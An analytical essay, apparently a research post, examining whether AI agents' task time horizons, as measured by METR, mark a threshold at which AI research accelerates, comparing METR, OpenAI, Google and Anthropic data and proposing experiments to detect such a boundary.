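Few people seem to have relied on the 2025 expectation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's own team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

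METR judged that agents below 20 hours were very unlikely to speed up researchers more than tenfold, and that judgement has held up better. Cotra infers that Anthropic's researchers may now be working about ten times as fast as before, and notes that staff informally estimate about 12 times. By then the best public models were above 20 hours. Both speed-up figures are rough, and Anthropic's internal models may be well ahead of its public ones, but nothing so far contradicts 20 hours as a lower limit.

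### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's update of 20 November included tasks that are relevant to automating AI research but whose results no program can score. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

In the second result, models that can finish about half of week-long software tasks still lagged behind people at scoring arguments, which presumably takes much less time than writing a compiler. An agent with a general ability to do tasks of up to 40 hours should have done as well as people.

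The first result, that none of the designs were useful, is harder to interpret because useful evaluations are difficult to invent and the staff of an evaluation organisation are demanding judges. It would mean more if the same researchers approved half of their colleagues' proposals than if they rejected nearly all of those too. The result still counts against the idea that agents can take over AI research once their time horizon is long enough, because deciding what to measure is a large part of that research.

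A likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer at once. It is much harder when the task is choosing a research direction, where success may take months to appear and people may disagree about it. Such training would lengthen time horizons on checkable tasks without improving judgement to match, however long those horizons became. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the weaker results on open-ended tasks.

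### Success rates on real research work

OpenAI has measured how well its agents do tasks that its own researchers give them. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

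The definition contains a duration but no success rate, so it is easy to overestimate what it implies. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. According to The Rundown AI, the success charts also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If those tasks fail more often than the rest, the charts overstate the success rate.

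OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. The company now said that agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied greatly by the kind of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

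By METR's formula, lengthening the tasks alone would lower an agent's success rate from 79% to 25% only if they became about 17 times as long, with a slope of 0.86, or about 60 times as long, with a slope of 0.6. The two kinds of work may also differ in length, but a company deciding what to delegate would learn more from the kind of task than from how many hours it takes.

Google reached a more reserved conclusion about its own research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on its October model, gives as its headline findings on AI research that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" and that people remained involved even as AI automated some components. Google's researchers presumably also had agents that had passed the work-day mark by then. If passing it were enough to transform research, Google should have noticed.

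### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons and compares them with the companies' internal results. At 80% success, he finds that the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

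Naam reconstructs a converted horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon must be about 12 minutes and Google's about 9.

An 80% success rate on 12-minute tasks is consistent with OpenAI's published success rate. If an agent completes 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of three-hour tasks, METR's formula gives it a slope of about 0.57 and a 50% time horizon of about 2.3 hours. That slope is close to the one for Claude Opus 4.6, so the two success rates could easily describe the same agent. The same curve gives the agent about a one-in-five chance of completing a task of 24 working hours, or three eight-hour days, which is roughly the "few days" in OpenAI's September definition.

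For benchmark results, METR's November figure is a better guide than a conversion from another index. The next table estimates the 80% time horizon by dividing a 50% time horizon of 40 hours by five or ten, the ratios between the two at typical slopes.

| Success rate | METR's suite, November 2026 | OpenAI's internal tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 40 hours | About 2.3 hours | 17 |
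| 80% | 4 to 8 hours | About 12 minutes | 20 to 40 |

Naam's ratio of 33 for OpenAI is therefore reasonable, though towards the high end. His ratio of 133 is unreasonable because an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% time horizon of at least 130 hours, more than three times what METR reported in November.

METR's chart could be right even if the ratio is large, because OpenAI and METR measure human time differently. OpenAI appears to count the hours of researchers who know the company's code, while METR times skilled newcomers. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers on the same fixes. At those ratios, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 2.3 hours would take a newcomer between 11 and 41 hours, which could account for most or all of the gap. But METR's few timings are also consistent with newcomers taking a fixed hour and a half longer. In that case, the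 task would take them under four hours, and a tenfold gap would remain.

One of the three objections Naam answers is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure for his comparison. This does little to weaken the 33-fold ratio, because METR's direct measurements lead to a similar result. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Nobody outside Anthropic can test this because the company has not published comparable data, and Naam reasonably criticises it for that.

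The third objection is that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible, since researchers often ask for things that turn out not to work. Impossible tasks lower an 80% time horizon far more than a 50% one. With a slope of 0.57, if a tenth of the tasks are impossible, the measured 80% horizon falls to less than a third of its value for the remaining tasks, while the 50% horizon falls by about a third. If a fifth are impossible, even a perfect agent can only just reach 80%. The comparison at 50% is therefore more reliable, and the gap there is still 17.

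Naam poses a more serious challenge with his claim that OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. Missing context cannot explain this if it multiplies every task's length by the same factor, because both horizons would then double at the same pace. The slower growth may reflect researchers handing over harder tasks as agents improve. OpenAI says its agents were handling increasingly complex work, and a three-hour task in October may have been more demanding than one in June. Four months is also too short to establish a different trend, since it covers only a little more than one doubling at the recent pace.

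For choosing a boundary, Naam is right that an agent at a work-week on METR's scale should not be expected to do what an experienced researcher does in a week. By OpenAI's figures, it succeeds half the time at work that takes such a researcher about two or three hours.

### Whether the timing points to a particular duration

The next table lists the main events alongside the longest time horizon at the time. The July figure is calculated by working backwards from 40 hours, assuming the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

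| Date | Longest 50% time horizon | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Minutes | An earlier near-doubling in the pace of progress |
| October 2025 | About 3.5 hours | Start of the faster period in METR's assessment |
| February to March 2026 | About 12 hours | Weeks-long software projects by agents |
| Mid-July 2026 | About 18 hours | Anthropic's models may already have met its threshold for accelerated research |
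| November 2026 | About 40 hours | METR publishes its estimate of doubled progress |

The faster period began before any measured model reached a work-day. METR suspects that causes other than AI were important at that stage, so AI's contribution may have become large only later, at 10, 20 or 30 hours. METR's main estimate cannot show when, because it only compares average progress in the faster period with average progress in the period before it.

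Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR charted an early version of Mythos in May, so the apparent jump falls somewhere between a work-day and a work-week. The jump came from the gaps between public releases. With Anthropic's unreleased models included, it disappears and progress looks like a sustained acceleration.

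People with far better information could not date the change precisely either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Time horizons had roughly doubled by early November, when Anthropic was still telling investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

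The acceleration of 2024 is an even better reason for caution, because it shows that progress can nearly double in pace without agents passing any duration proposed as a threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when models could complete tasks of only a few minutes. That is almost exactly the increase that METR now estimates for Anthropic. Epoch AI attributes the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It also coincided with more emphasis on reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the latest acceleration comes on top of the earlier one.

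Spending changed along with the models. By November, Udinmwen reports, some OpenAI researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Experiments per active researcher at the company reached a record in August, but according to eWeek, the agents' contribution is hard to isolate because so much more computing power had become available. METR found that, for Anthropic, training compute does not explain the acceleration, but did not establish how much came from extra computing power for experiments and for running the agents.

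Revenue, which pays for that computing power, also grew faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would speed up even if neither company grew faster. Someone studying the combined figures could mistake this shift for an effect of models passing the work-day threshold.

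### Recording what would reveal a boundary

A pilot experiment from late November avoids several of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they reached that result about 1.8 times as fast.

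Models were assigned at random and the task stayed the same, so neither a growing budget nor a shift towards harder work can explain the difference. However, the pilot has only one task, of a kind at which Opus 4.6 is unusually strong, so a newer model's advantage could be larger on other kinds of task. The pilot also cannot test a work-day boundary, because the central estimate for Opus 4.6 was already above eight hours.

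A version designed for that purpose would use five or six models with time horizons from about 3 to 80 hours, give them the same tools and budget, and include tasks of several lengths and kinds. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon made people 1.3 times as fast. Moving from Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours to Opus 4.6 at 12 would then make them about 1.4 times as fast, and another step of the same size, from 12 to 27 hours, should have the same effect. If the first step tripled people's speed and the second added a few per cent, something would have changed near a work-day. The researchers should state in advance how large a jump would count, because with several models and tasks some step will look unusual by chance.

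Companies could also learn more from their internal records. They would need to rerun a fixed set of real tasks with each new model and record how long each task takes an insider and a newcomer. Each result should show whether a person intervened and whether the outcome was uncertain. Every range of task lengths should include tasks that require judgement, so that companies can see when a model has improved only on checkable work.

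Analysts also need the date on which staff began using each internal model. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI work with models that outsiders see months later or never, so public release dates are the wrong dates for studying effects inside the company. With the internal dates, and monthly figures for staff and for computing power by use, analysts could compare companies that reached the same time horizon at different times. If research sped up at each company shortly after its own agents passed 40 hours, regardless of the month in which they did so, that would be good evidence for a work-week boundary. If research sped up at the companies in the same months while their agents had different time horizons, a shared cause such as new tools or cheaper computing power would be more likely.
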